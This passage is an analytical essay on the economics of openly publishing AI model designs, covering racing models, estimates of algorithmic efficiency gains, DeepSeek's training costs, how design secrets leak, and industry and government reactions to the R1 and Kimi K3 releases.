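*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) finds a more complicated relationship. It models an established developer that knows a competitor will arrive later, and a customer that builds an application on the developer's AI model. The developer can publish documentation, tools or weights that make its AI model easier to adapt, but some of this material would also help the customer switch to the competitor. Meanwhile, the customer learns from experience how to get good results from the developer's AI model, and in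 the basic version of the analysis this knowledge is useless with any other.

The developer's best choice depends on how much the customer learns:

| How much the customer learns | Fee | Openness | The developer's aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | High | Full | Earn as much as possible before the customer leaves |
| A moderate amount | High | Restricted | Make leaving harder |
| A lot | Low | Greater, but not full | Encourage use, so that experience keeps the customer |

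A law that requires full openness could therefore backfire. A developer that would have charged a low fee to keep its customer might expect to lose the customer anyway, and raise the fee until then. The customer would then do less to improve its application. Xu and colleagues find conditions under which this early loss is larger than the later benefit of switching more easily. The problem can disappear if the customer's experience is also useful with other models.

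A near-human system could probably do much of the work of moving an application from one model to another, so customers would have less reason to stay with one developer. This case is closest to the top row, where the developer opens fully and charges a high fee. But the developer can charge that fee only while customers must pay it to use the model, and after a full release, cloud companies could train and sell their own copies. The result therefore supports publishing good tools and documentation much more than it supports publishing the design.

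### Racing and safety

The models above treat a faster competitor only as a commercial problem. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) also includes the risk that the winner's system causes a disaster. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is s, its system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

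A team gets 1 if its own system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's system works. The paper calls e "enmity", meaning how much a team minds losing. μ measures how much skill matters. If μ is small, teams differ little in skill, and a weak team can win by cutting back on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: no team knows anyone's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for three illustrative sets of numbers:

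| Teams, importance of skill and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, μ = 4, e = 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 teams, μ = 4, e = 1 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 2 teams, μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The last column comes from the safety level, s, that the most capable team chooses to protect its lead. Let D be its capability minus that of the second team. The second team can win only by reducing its own safety to just below s − D, which would be worth about s − D to it. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The second team will therefore hold back as long as s is no more than D/e, so the leader chooses that level, up to a maximum of 1. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster. If it did not know how close the second team was, it could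 not set its safety level this precisely.

Ignorance is always safest in this model, but more knowledge is not always more dangerous. In the bottom row, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. When teams don't much mind losing, a fairly small visible lead is enough to discourage the second team, so the leader can be careful.

This result is about knowing what competitors can do, not how they do it. If a firm announced a near-human system but kept the design secret, other firms would mostly learn what it could do, whereas publishing the design would also make them more capable. Bostrom argues that if everyone had the same algorithms or code, developers would differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them would be close to the front. He therefore expects openness to tighten the race and leave the leader less time for safety work.

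In Armstrong's model, a lead of 0.8 with an enmity of 1 gives a safety level of 0.8. If publishing the design cut the lead to 0.2, safety would fall to 0.2 and the chance of disaster would rise from 20 to 80 percent. Enmity would then have to fall to 0.25 to restore the original level of safety.

Publishing might lower enmity somewhat. Bostrom thinks developers would have less reason to put speed before safety if they expected to share in the benefits even after losing, and that early openness might commit firms to sharing later. Armstrong and colleagues also list sharing discoveries as one way to build trust. However, a firm could promise to share its profits or give everyone access to its system without publishing the design. That would make losing less bad without shrinking the leader's advantage, so it looks like the safer way to get the same benefit.

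Publication would also help small groups compete in whatever research remained. Bostrom imagines that building an AI requires several key ideas. If a lone researcher has a 10 percent chance of finding any one of them in a given period, a group of ten has about a 65 percent chance. When only one idea is missing, the group is 6.5 times as likely as the individual to find it. When three are missing, the group is about 276 times as likely to find all three. A large firm that publishes most of the ideas therefore gives up much of the advantage of its larger research staff, though it still has more chips for experiments.

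The model probably understates the danger of publishing a design that is cheap to build, because in the model only the winner builds a system. With such a design, the losers could build systems too, and their safety levels would also matter. In other ways, the model may be too pessimistic. Every team in it dislikes every other team equally and immediately settles on the safety level that competition pushes it towards. It also has no regulator and no agreements between teams.

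Later models, several of which Mladenovic and colleagues review, relax some of these assumptions. Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts found in 2020 that the result depends heavily on how quickly a developer can win. Developers who ignore safety win a short race, but what is best for a developer conflicts with what is best for society only under certain conditions, so regulation is not always needed. Cimpeanu and colleagues found in 2022 that the conflict eased when a few developers had many more connections and much more influence than the rest. Young's 2025 model is mainly about regulation, but it comes closest to covering the publication of a design because it lets developers share resources. These models weaken the claim that every race leads to reckless behaviour, but they do not show that publishing a powerful design would make a race safer.

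### Whether laggards open and leaders close

A simple test is to compare each firm's place in the race with what it releases. *Kimi K3*, a July 2026 Interconnects essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, ranks eight developers by the performance of their best models.

| Rank | Developer and model | Weights in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | Closed |
| 2 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed |
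| 3 | Moonshot AI, Kimi K3 | Open from 27 July |
| 4 | SpaceXAI, Grok 4.5 | Closed |
| 5 | Z.ai, GLM-5.2 | Open |
| 6 | Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed |
| 7 | Google DeepMind, Gemini Flash 3.5 | Closed |
| 8 | Alibaba, Qwen 3.7 Max | Closed, but Alibaba had promised to open Qwen 3.8 |

The two leaders kept their best models closed, as predicted. But of the six firms behind them, only two had opened their best models, or three if Alibaba kept its promise. Kimi K3 was closer to the front than the closed models from SpaceXAI, Meta and Google. A firm's country is a better guide to its openness than its rank, because all five American firms were closed and the three Chinese firms had opened their best models or planned to. This is one writer's ranking of eight firms at a single moment, so it shows little more than that rank alone is a poor predictor.

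According to The Decoder, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote on X that month that he was surprised the Chinese government allowed companies to publish such powerful models. He put 75 percent of the explanation down to "strategic blindness", because he thought the Communist Party did not see AI as a threat to human survival. He attributed the rest mainly to China's shortage of chips for serving customers, which he described as an unintended effect of American export controls.

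The percentages are about why the government allows the releases. Ball thought the companies themselves acted partly out of ideology and partly because they were behind and knew that few people would pay for Chinese models below the frontier. The second reason fits the model of Qiu and colleagues, in which a developer gives up little by opening a weak model.

Ball works for a competitor, and his percentages are guesses. Kimi K3 also fits poorly with the claim that few people would pay. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling the model because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Customers were willing to pay for at least this model, though it was very close to the frontier.

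The chip shortage is therefore the more convincing part of his explanation for Moonshot. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that publishing weights lets a company use computing power other firms have already built. Cloud companies can run Kimi K3 for customers Moonshot could not serve, while Moonshot still sells its own subscriptions and API access. Chan said that limited computing power makes this strategy more attractive, though Scientific American notes that export controls do not fully explain why Chinese developers publish. Lambert thinks they began doing so because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially from the San Francisco Bay Area.

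These reasons depend more on what a firm lacks than on its rank. Google and Meta already have huge numbers of users and plenty of chips, so they would gain less from opening their best models than Moonshot does. In Mladenovic and colleagues' model, this means their δ is smaller. This makes the model fit the table better but also makes it harder to test, because nobody can measure δ or Δ directly, and almost any release decision can be explained afterwards by choosing suitable values.

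Leaders may also learn more from laggards than the model implies. Moonshot says that changes to architecture, training and data made Kimi K3's scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's. Lambert notes that one of the architectural ideas built on academic work published in late 2024, and that Alibaba adopted a related design. A competitor with many more chips could gain more from an efficient method than the small firm that published it. But Anthropic and OpenAI may already have similar methods, and Moonshot may not have published everything behind the 2.5 figure.

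A release can also hurt the leaders, which would make Δ negative. Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", arguing that they slow AI development by discouraging investment. Lambert agrees that free models cut the closed laboratories' profits, leaving them less to spend on new models and making money harder to raise. He doesn't expect this to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies. A laggard that depends less than its rivals on selling AI could still gain by publishing the kind of model they would otherwise have charged for.

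Firms also open some models and keep others closed. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) lists open releases up to August 2025. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral had released leading models, OpenAI and Google lighter ones, and xAI an older version of its model. This fits the opening rule fairly well if each release is a separate decision. A leader can gain goodwill and outside improvements by releasing a small model from which its closest competitors learn almost nothing.

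Licences can also limit what rivals gain. Foster notes that the licence for Alibaba's Qwen1.5 allowed free use only by companies with fewer than 100 million users, and that both Alibaba and Meta barred people from using their models' outputs to train competing language models. Terms like these let a firm keep most of the benefits of openness while giving less to its largest competitors. But they are weaker protection than secrecy, because the owner has to detect a breach and then act on it.

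Whether a firm releases its model depends on what others have published as well as on the firm's place in the race. Stanford HAI reports that the Chinese company Baidu had kept its models closed but later released the weights of some of its flagship systems. By then, developers around the world were using free models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. When a good free model is available, a closed one of similar quality earns less, and releasing it gives rivals little they don't already have.

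A firm that discovered a near-human design would be in a different position from any of these companies. Neither Moonshot nor Z.ai was ahead of Anthropic and OpenAI when it published, but this firm could no longer assume that the leaders had little to learn from it. If it was short of chips, it would want other companies' computing power, as Moonshot did. But because the design would be so valuable, the firm could instead get that power by licensing the design to a cloud company and keeping it from everyone else.

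## Whether the design or the compute is scarce, and how long a secret lasts

A cloud company would pay for an exclusive licence only if it couldn't soon work out the design itself. It would also worry less about publication if its rivals lacked the chips to use a published design. The value of a secret design therefore depends on how much of a system's ability comes from knowledge rather than computing power, and on how quickly other firms catch up. Researchers have tried to measure both.

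### How fast old abilities become cheap

Researchers usually measure the value of better methods and data by how much compute they save. If a developer can match last year's best model with a sixth of the compute, training has become six times as efficient.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at that figure. They first put 1,324 test results for 179 models onto one scale of ability, on which the original GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, Meta had used the same recipe to train models of different sizes, so the differences in ability show what extra compute buys when the method stays the same. Their equation is:

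ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. Across the three families, k averaged 0.168, and among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed level of ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

The estimate of k is the weak point because it rests on only twelve models. The Llama 2 family alone implies a fall by a factor of 4 a year and the Llama 3.1 family a factor of 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no improvement) to 50. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

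The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, measured the fall more directly in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each score on an index of ten tests, the paper finds the least compute anyone had used to reach it and tracks how that record fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall across scores was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. The author's overall guess for the next year was 20-fold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200.

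MIRI's figure is higher partly because it includes models that learned from other models' answers, which Ho and colleagues left out. Including these models makes sense for a firm estimating how soon others will catch up, because followers will use any model they can get.

However, the method is sensitive to odd cases. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one of the scores, using a great deal of compute, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with much less. The trend for that score came out at about 30,000 times a year, though nobody had made a tenfold discovery in that week. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Ho paper, argued in the comments that such results showed the method was unreliable. He also thought two inefficient models were driving the whole result, but withdrew this after the author removed them and still got 44 times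 for the weighted average. Shah agreed that the older figure of about 3 times a year was too low for catching up.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published estimates, whose error bars run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its author settles on 10 times, with a likely range of 2 to 50, but says his guess might change from day to day. He also describes a serious criticism of his earlier work, which assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. Dropping that assumption could make the estimated rate as much as nine times slower.

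The costly version of the reference case needs 500 times as much compute as the cheap version. The table gives the time training costs would take to fall 500-fold at these rates, at which point the costly version would cost what the cheap one does now.

| Yearly fall in compute | Time for a 500-fold fall |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 9 years |
| 3 times | 5.7 years |
| 6 times | 3.5 years |
| 10 times | 2.7 years |
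| 20 times | 2.1 years |
| 50 times | 1.6 years |

A firm that published the costly version could expect small groups to afford it within a decade even at the slower rates, and in two to four years at the central estimates. Cheaper chips would shorten that further. This assumes that a near-human design would become cheaper at the same rate as today's language models, which nobody can know in advance.

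### Reaching a new level

All of these estimates describe the cost of matching a level that somebody has already reached, so the savings don't apply to a developer that wants to be first.

Ho and colleagues found that the ability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year. Better methods and data contributed about 0.3 units of that, and larger training runs contributed the rest. A developer that kept the same methods would have had to multiply its compute by about 26 every year to keep up (e^(0.55 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 26). One that improved its methods at the usual rate but never used more compute would have advanced at a little over half the speed of the frontier.

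The leading developers have increased both training compute and spending. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 25 times as much training compute as GPT-4, released 28 months earlier. That is growth of about 4 times a year. Sam Altman said in 2023 that training OpenAI's models cost "much more" than $100 million, according to TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train.

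The compute needed for a given ability falls quickly, even though the compute used to train the best model is growing fast. A follower can therefore match GPT-4's abilities for a small fraction of what OpenAI paid and still be unable to afford to train the next frontier model.

Publishing a design would let a follower skip the wait for better methods. If the design was a year ahead of everyone else's, Ho and colleagues' central estimate implies that a firm using it could match competitors that had six times as much compute but still used the old methods. This would be very valuable to a company with 20,000 chips, but only until competitors with 120,000 adopted the design too.

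### What DeepSeek actually spent

People who think compute is a weak barrier often point to DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024 with a stated training cost of about $5.6 million. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) bases this figure on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for less than two months. Pretraining cost $5.328 million, extending the amount of text the model could handle at once cost $238,000, and the final stage of training cost $10,000.

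The figure is plausible for what it covers. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1?* calculates that pretraining took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP and says DeepSeek's numbers are, if anything, high for a model of this kind. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to the model's size and predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. It concludes that DeepSeek's architecture follows the known relationship between size and cost.

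DeepSeek's report states that the $5.6 million leaves out earlier research and the experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. The company also did more than rent chips for two months. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) examined its costs in *DeepSeek Debates*, for the research firm SemiAnalysis. According to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed*, they estimated that the company behind DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation and had spent about $1.6 billion on servers and $944 million on running them. Deccan Herald's *How much did it cost to train DeepSeek?* gives SemiAnalysis's estimate for the servers as $1.3 billion.

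The $1.6 billion covers more than V3, although some coverage treated it as the model's real cost. DeepSeek's owner also used the chips for financial modelling, and the servers will go on to train other models. By the same estimate, the final run used only about 4 percent of the chips. A company with just 2,048 chips could have repeated V3's training from the recipe, but it would have struggled to develop the recipe itself.

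DeepSeek reported an even lower cost, $294,000, for R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. The peer-reviewed version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes about 198 hours of training for an early version and about 80 hours for R1 itself, both on 512 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, this comes to $285,000, nearly all of the reported total. But R1 started from V3, so the $294,000 comes on top of about $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek also used older chips for its early experiments.

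R1's training cost shows that a valuable idea can be very cheap to add to a finished model. Anyone who had V3's weights and knew the method could have added R1's reasoning ability for less than the price of a house in many cities. If the secret part of a near-human design were a similar late training step, the cost of compute would hardly slow anyone down.

*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, reports the calendar time each stage took rather than relying on a single dollar figure. At $2 per chip-hour, the computing time for the largest model would cost $2.75 million, but this covers applying the team's best recipe and leaves out major changes or new research. The team also had to rerun parts of the later training with different settings, because the theory for those stages is weak and the best settings depend on the base model. One round tested four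 settings at once, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. A team that received a published design would face some of this tuning too if it changed the data or the size of the model.

### Why rich firms might gain more from the same design

An improvement may save a larger proportion of compute in a large training run than in a small one. Epoch AI's newsletter describes experiments that compared the Transformer with an older kind of language network. The Transformer reached the same quality with 6.3 times less compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3×10¹⁶ FLOP. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a saving of more than 20,000 times, but this is a very long extrapolation because no experiment went beyond 10¹⁸ FLOP.

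If a near-human design behaved like this, a small group could follow it exactly and still gain much less than a large firm. The costly version of the reference case would then favour the richest readers even more than its training cost alone would. A small laboratory would also find it harder to discover such a design, because the advantage might be too small to notice in experiments it could afford.

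The same newsletter argues that better data explains much of the progress that researchers had credited to better algorithms. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain in efficiency each year would make V3's training about a million times as efficient. It is hard to believe that changes in architecture alone could produce such a gain. Meanwhile, developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text and to examples that other models wrote for a specific purpose.

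The data recipe may well be the scarcest part of a design. Open-weight releases leave it out, so only a full release would give it to rivals.

A near-human system might weaken the link between chips and progress by doing the research itself. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers whether the self-improvement loop that Yudkowsky described could run on better software alone. If so, it says, limits on hardware would not stop AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly. The outcome depends on whether each increase in research effort improves software quality at least proportionally. Epoch AI's newsletter says existing estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. It adds that the loop could stall if the best improvements only work in very large training runs, because AI researchers would then also need more chips.

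If the loop works without extra chips, even a small group with a near-human design could get well beyond the near-human level. Otherwise, the design would help the group build a near-human system but not improve it much further.

### How far behind the followers are

The most common measure of how long a lead lasts compares the best closed models with the best open-weight ones. Mozilla reports Epoch AI's estimate that open models were about four months behind on average in 2026. Mozilla also calculated a lag of 4.4 months using data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete by how long those tasks would take a skilled person.

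The task length that closed models can handle doubles about every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead lets them handle tasks 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. Mozilla found that the task length for open models was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction, and one strong closed model could change the trend.

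The lag also depends on the task. On a test of finding several facts in a very long text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 percent and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41 percent. But Moonshot's Kimi K3 took first place when developers compared website code without knowing which model had written it. A near-human system has to do most kinds of mental work, so its lead would last until competitors caught up on their weakest tasks too.

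Competitors with closed models may be as close behind the leader as those with open models. Ho and colleagues found in late 2025 that the ten best models, from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of each other, or a little over four months of progress at 0.55 units a year.

All of these figures measure how long others take to match an ability, not how long they take to learn the design. Moonshot can equal Anthropic on a test without knowing how Anthropic trained its model, and Anthropic may still have methods that would help Moonshot. An equally good rival system is a problem for a firm that wants to sell a near-human system, however the rival built it. The rival's design matters more to a firm worried about careless builders, because that design may be the one that leaks or gets published.

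The lag could also be much longer for a real breakthrough. Following a leader in language models was fairly easy because competitors had worked on the same general approach for years. If a firm found something like the simple method Byrnes expects, competitors might not know where to look. But they might instead catch up faster than usual, since a method that needs little compute would not require new data centres.

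### How a secret gets out

*Independent discovery.* OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without publishing the training method. DeepSeek released R1 about four months later. R1 learned by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers, and DeepSeek says it developed habits such as checking its own work without following examples written by people. OpenAI's announcement had shown competitors that reasoning models worked, which probably saved them a lot of wasted effort. After DeepSeek published its method, other researchers adopted it almost immediately. Huan Sun, a researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that R1 might have inspired nearly all work of this kind in 2025.

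One reason to expect this to happen again is that the remaining steps to AGI may already be roughly known. Many engineers could list the missing abilities, such as remembering what happened over months of work, and several plausible ways to provide each one. If AGI only requires choosing well among known parts, many teams with enough compute could get there soon after the first. But a list of parts leaves out much of what a team needs to know to build the system. If data and scale matter as much as Epoch AI's newsletter suggests, two teams with the same list could get very different results.

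Google and OpenAI have slowed the spread of written results by limiting what they publish, but staff still change jobs, as Goertzel pointed out. A firm can forbid them to copy files, but they will remember which ideas failed and can tell their next employer what not to try. Less might leak this way if AI systems did most of the research, since fewer people would know the whole design. A company can also monitor and erase its AI systems in ways that its employees would never accept.

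A design is easier to steal than weights. A large model's weights can take up hundreds of gigabytes, while the code and a written account of the data recipe are far smaller and so easier to copy unnoticed. But the thief would still need the same chips as anyone building from a published design.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, can take very little compute. Epoch AI's newsletter gives the example of DistilBERT, a small copy of the language model BERT that kept 97 percent of the original's abilities and took 3 percent of the compute. DeepSeek used distillation to pass R1's reasoning on to smaller models, with about 800,000 examples averaging some 5,400 word fragments each. The whole set came to about 4.3 billion word fragments, or 0.03 percent of the 14.8 trillion in V3's pretraining data.

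In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That would be about twenty times as many examples as DeepSeek used to train other models to reason like R1. Anthropic's evidence came from its own records, which outsiders can't check, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the companies' models learned from them.

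OpenAI researchers had made a similar charge against DeepSeek a year earlier, according to press reports. DeepSeek's researchers told the referees of the R1 paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the base model had been trained on AI-generated text, which is all over the web. Sun found the reply as convincing as a published reply can be. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the paper, couldn't be completely sure, but said other laboratories' attempts to replicate the work suggested that DeepSeek hadn't needed OpenAI's examples.

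Distillation would not give a rival the design, and it requires access to the model. A firm that kept a near-human system entirely to itself would prevent distillation but give up the income from selling access. Preventing distillation is an argument for Kantrowitz's strategy that he didn't make.

### Whether the leaders will hide their systems

Measures of the lag start from a model's release date, but the company may have had the model for some time by then. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo guesses that a new ability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it. If so, open models that trail released models by four months would trail the best internal systems by seven to thirteen months, less any time the open developers take to release their own.

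Kokotajlo expects this gap to grow as companies approach AGI, which he defines as a system equal to the best people at every mental task, a stricter standard than near-human. He thinks the leaders of the first project will use the system to automate their own research and tell almost nobody, because they will fear public anger, faster competition and a government order to stop. He does expect them to tell the White House, because a president who already knows is less likely to side with a whistleblower. A few dozen people would then be responsible for judging whether the system was safe.

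He doesn't think this secrecy would work against foreign governments. The Manhattan Project hid the atomic bomb from the American Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He expects the Chinese government to learn what is happening through spying and hacking, even if it fails to get the weights and code. In his view, the secret would mostly keep the public and independent scientists uninformed.

Kokotajlo once opposed openness because he thought it would start a race. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can either way. But he doesn't want companies to publish the weights or the design, since terrorists could use them. He proposes that companies publish what their best internal systems can do and why they believe them safe, and let at least ten thousand outside researchers use the systems under close monitoring. In Bostrom's terms, this is openness about capabilities and safety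 but not about science and code.

His analogy with the Manhattan Project supports a weaker conclusion about the design than about the news. Soviet spies obtained technical details of the bomb, but the Soviet Union still took four years after the first American test to explode its own, partly because it had to build the factories. A government that stole an AGI design would face a similar delay if the system needed many chips and the government lacked them, but not if the system needed few. Kokotajlo also points out that a system that has to learn from millions of customers can't be kept secret even at the start.

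A company that wanted to hide a finished system would also have investors who wanted to see products, and any large data centre it used would be visible from the air. But a data centre that serves customers looks much like one that runs secret research, and the company could keep selling an older model to pay for the new one.

### What would settle the two questions

The clearest test of whether knowledge or compute is scarcer would be for a firm to publish a complete recipe for a frontier model and for groups with very different budgets to follow it. Knowledge would be scarcer if groups with a few thousand chips could produce models close to the original, and compute would be scarcer if only the richest firms could. A cheaper substitute would be to repeat the comparison of old and new architectures in much larger training runs, to see whether the compute savings keep growing.

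A forecast from the MIRI discussion can be used to test how fast the compute needed to catch up falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* starts from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which took an estimated 3.8×10²⁴ FLOP to train and scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index in September 2025. It predicted that by 29 September 2026 somebody would reach a score of 65 with about 1.9×10²³ FLOP, a twentieth as much. Shah predicted 3×10²³, a thirteenth as much. Artificial Analysis has since revised the index, so checking the forecasts requires scoring the old and new models on the same version.

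Testing how long a secret design stays exclusive would require a firm to announce a new ability without selling access to it or publishing anything about the method. The time until another firm showed the same ability would then reflect independent discovery, staff moves and theft, but not distillation. The comparison of o1 and R1 comes close, but OpenAI was selling access to o1 during the four months between them. It would also help to know when each leading laboratory first had an ability internally. Companies could record these dates now and disclose them later without revealing their methods.

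## How large firms have responded to powerful open releases

DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1 within about four months, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came close to the best closed models in July 2026. These are the nearest events so far to the publication of a near-human design. Both companies published weights and described their methods, but withheld much of their training data. Neither model was clearly better than what the leading laboratories already had. Large firms' reactions are therefore fairly good evidence of what they do when something almost as good as their own product becomes free, but weaker evidence of what they would do if the free product were better.

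### The reaction to DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025 and charged about a twenty-seventh of what OpenAI charged for o1. Large firms began to respond within days.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 23 January | Altman promises free ChatGPT users OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3-mini |
| 27 January | Nvidia's shares fall 17 percent, a loss of nearly $600 billion and a one-day record for an American company |
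| 29 January | Microsoft offers R1 to its cloud customers and makes OpenAI's o1 free in its Copilot assistant |
| 31 January | OpenAI releases o3-mini at 63 percent below the price of o1-mini |
| 5 February | Google gives free users of its Gemini app a reasoning model |
| 31 March | Altman announces that OpenAI will publish an open-weight model |
| 5 August | OpenAI publishes gpt-oss |

Investors sold Nvidia's shares because they thought that if DeepSeek could build a strong model with few chips, other companies might buy fewer. Satya Nadella of Microsoft instead expected people to use far more AI once it became cheaper, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. Nvidia's shares rose almost 9 percent the day after the sell-off, and by July the company was worth $4 trillion.

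The largest buyers of chips raised their spending plans after DeepSeek released R1. Four days after the release, Meta said it would spend $60–65 billion on data centres and equipment in 2025, and by October it expected to spend $70–72 billion. Between February and October, Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised its plan for the year from $75 billion to $91–93 billion, and Amazon raised its plan from about $100 billion to about $125 billion.

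Only some of the price cuts were a response to R1. OpenAI had announced o3-mini in December 2024, so that model would have come out anyway. But Altman wrote on 27 January that OpenAI would bring some releases forward, and he welcomed DeepSeek as a new competitor. Microsoft's reaction was more surprising. It held a large stake in OpenAI, yet it began renting out computers to run R1 nine days after DeepSeek published the model.

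On 31 January a Reddit user asked Altman whether OpenAI would consider publishing model weights and research. He replied that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that it wasn't OpenAI's highest priority. The company then delayed its open model twice, the second time for more safety tests.

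The larger gpt-oss model has 117 billion parameters, and OpenAI said it performed nearly as well as o4-mini, a small closed model that it was then selling. Two days later OpenAI released GPT-5, a much stronger model, but did not release its weights. OpenAI thus gave away a kind of model that DeepSeek and others had already made cheap, and kept charging for its best one.

Other firms studied R1 closely. The Information reported that Meta had set up four groups of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had built such a capable model with so few resources. Hugging Face began a public project to rebuild the data and code that DeepSeek had not released.

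OpenAI could respond this calmly partly because it had already shown o3, a stronger reasoning model, in December. A laboratory can answer a rival's free model by releasing a better one if it has one nearly ready. If someone published a near-human design ahead of everything else, the other laboratories would have nothing better to release.

### The reaction to Kimi K3

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* introduced K3 as the first open model with roughly three trillion parameters. Lambert noted in Interconnects that K3 ranked second on one general index of model quality and third on another. He concluded that the gap between open and closed models, or between Chinese and American ones, had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, from six to nine.

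K3's results were uneven, though. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), an independent British test found K3 far behind the frontier models in hacking and also behind in mathematics.

Moonshot kept some control over how others could use its Kimi K3 model. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* reports that any company that sells access to models and earns more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. Moonshot could therefore charge the cloud companies best placed to undercut it. It also withheld the complete training data and parts of the training process, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*.

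The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 1.4 percent the day after Kimi K3's launch, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. That was less than half its loss of about 3 percent on the worst day after R1's release in 2025. Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) called K3 good news for Nvidia's shareholders, because running the full model takes several million dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Anthropic and OpenAI had more reason to worry, since they would have to compete with K3.

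The political reaction was much stronger than in 2025. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from Anthropic's Fable model. Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reports that the White House also accused the company of using Nvidia chips improperly and threatened sanctions. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from architectural changes. The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute. Lambert thought distillation had contributed little, while The Decoder thought K3's weakness in hacking and mathematics might be a sign of it.

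### The July letter and what Washington decided

American companies also fought one another behind the scenes. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a New York Times account in which OpenAI and Anthropic urged the government to restrict their Chinese competitors on national security grounds. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta prepared a reply because they worried that the two companies would use the restrictions to lock in their own position. At the time, officials were discussing sanctions, a trade blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models.

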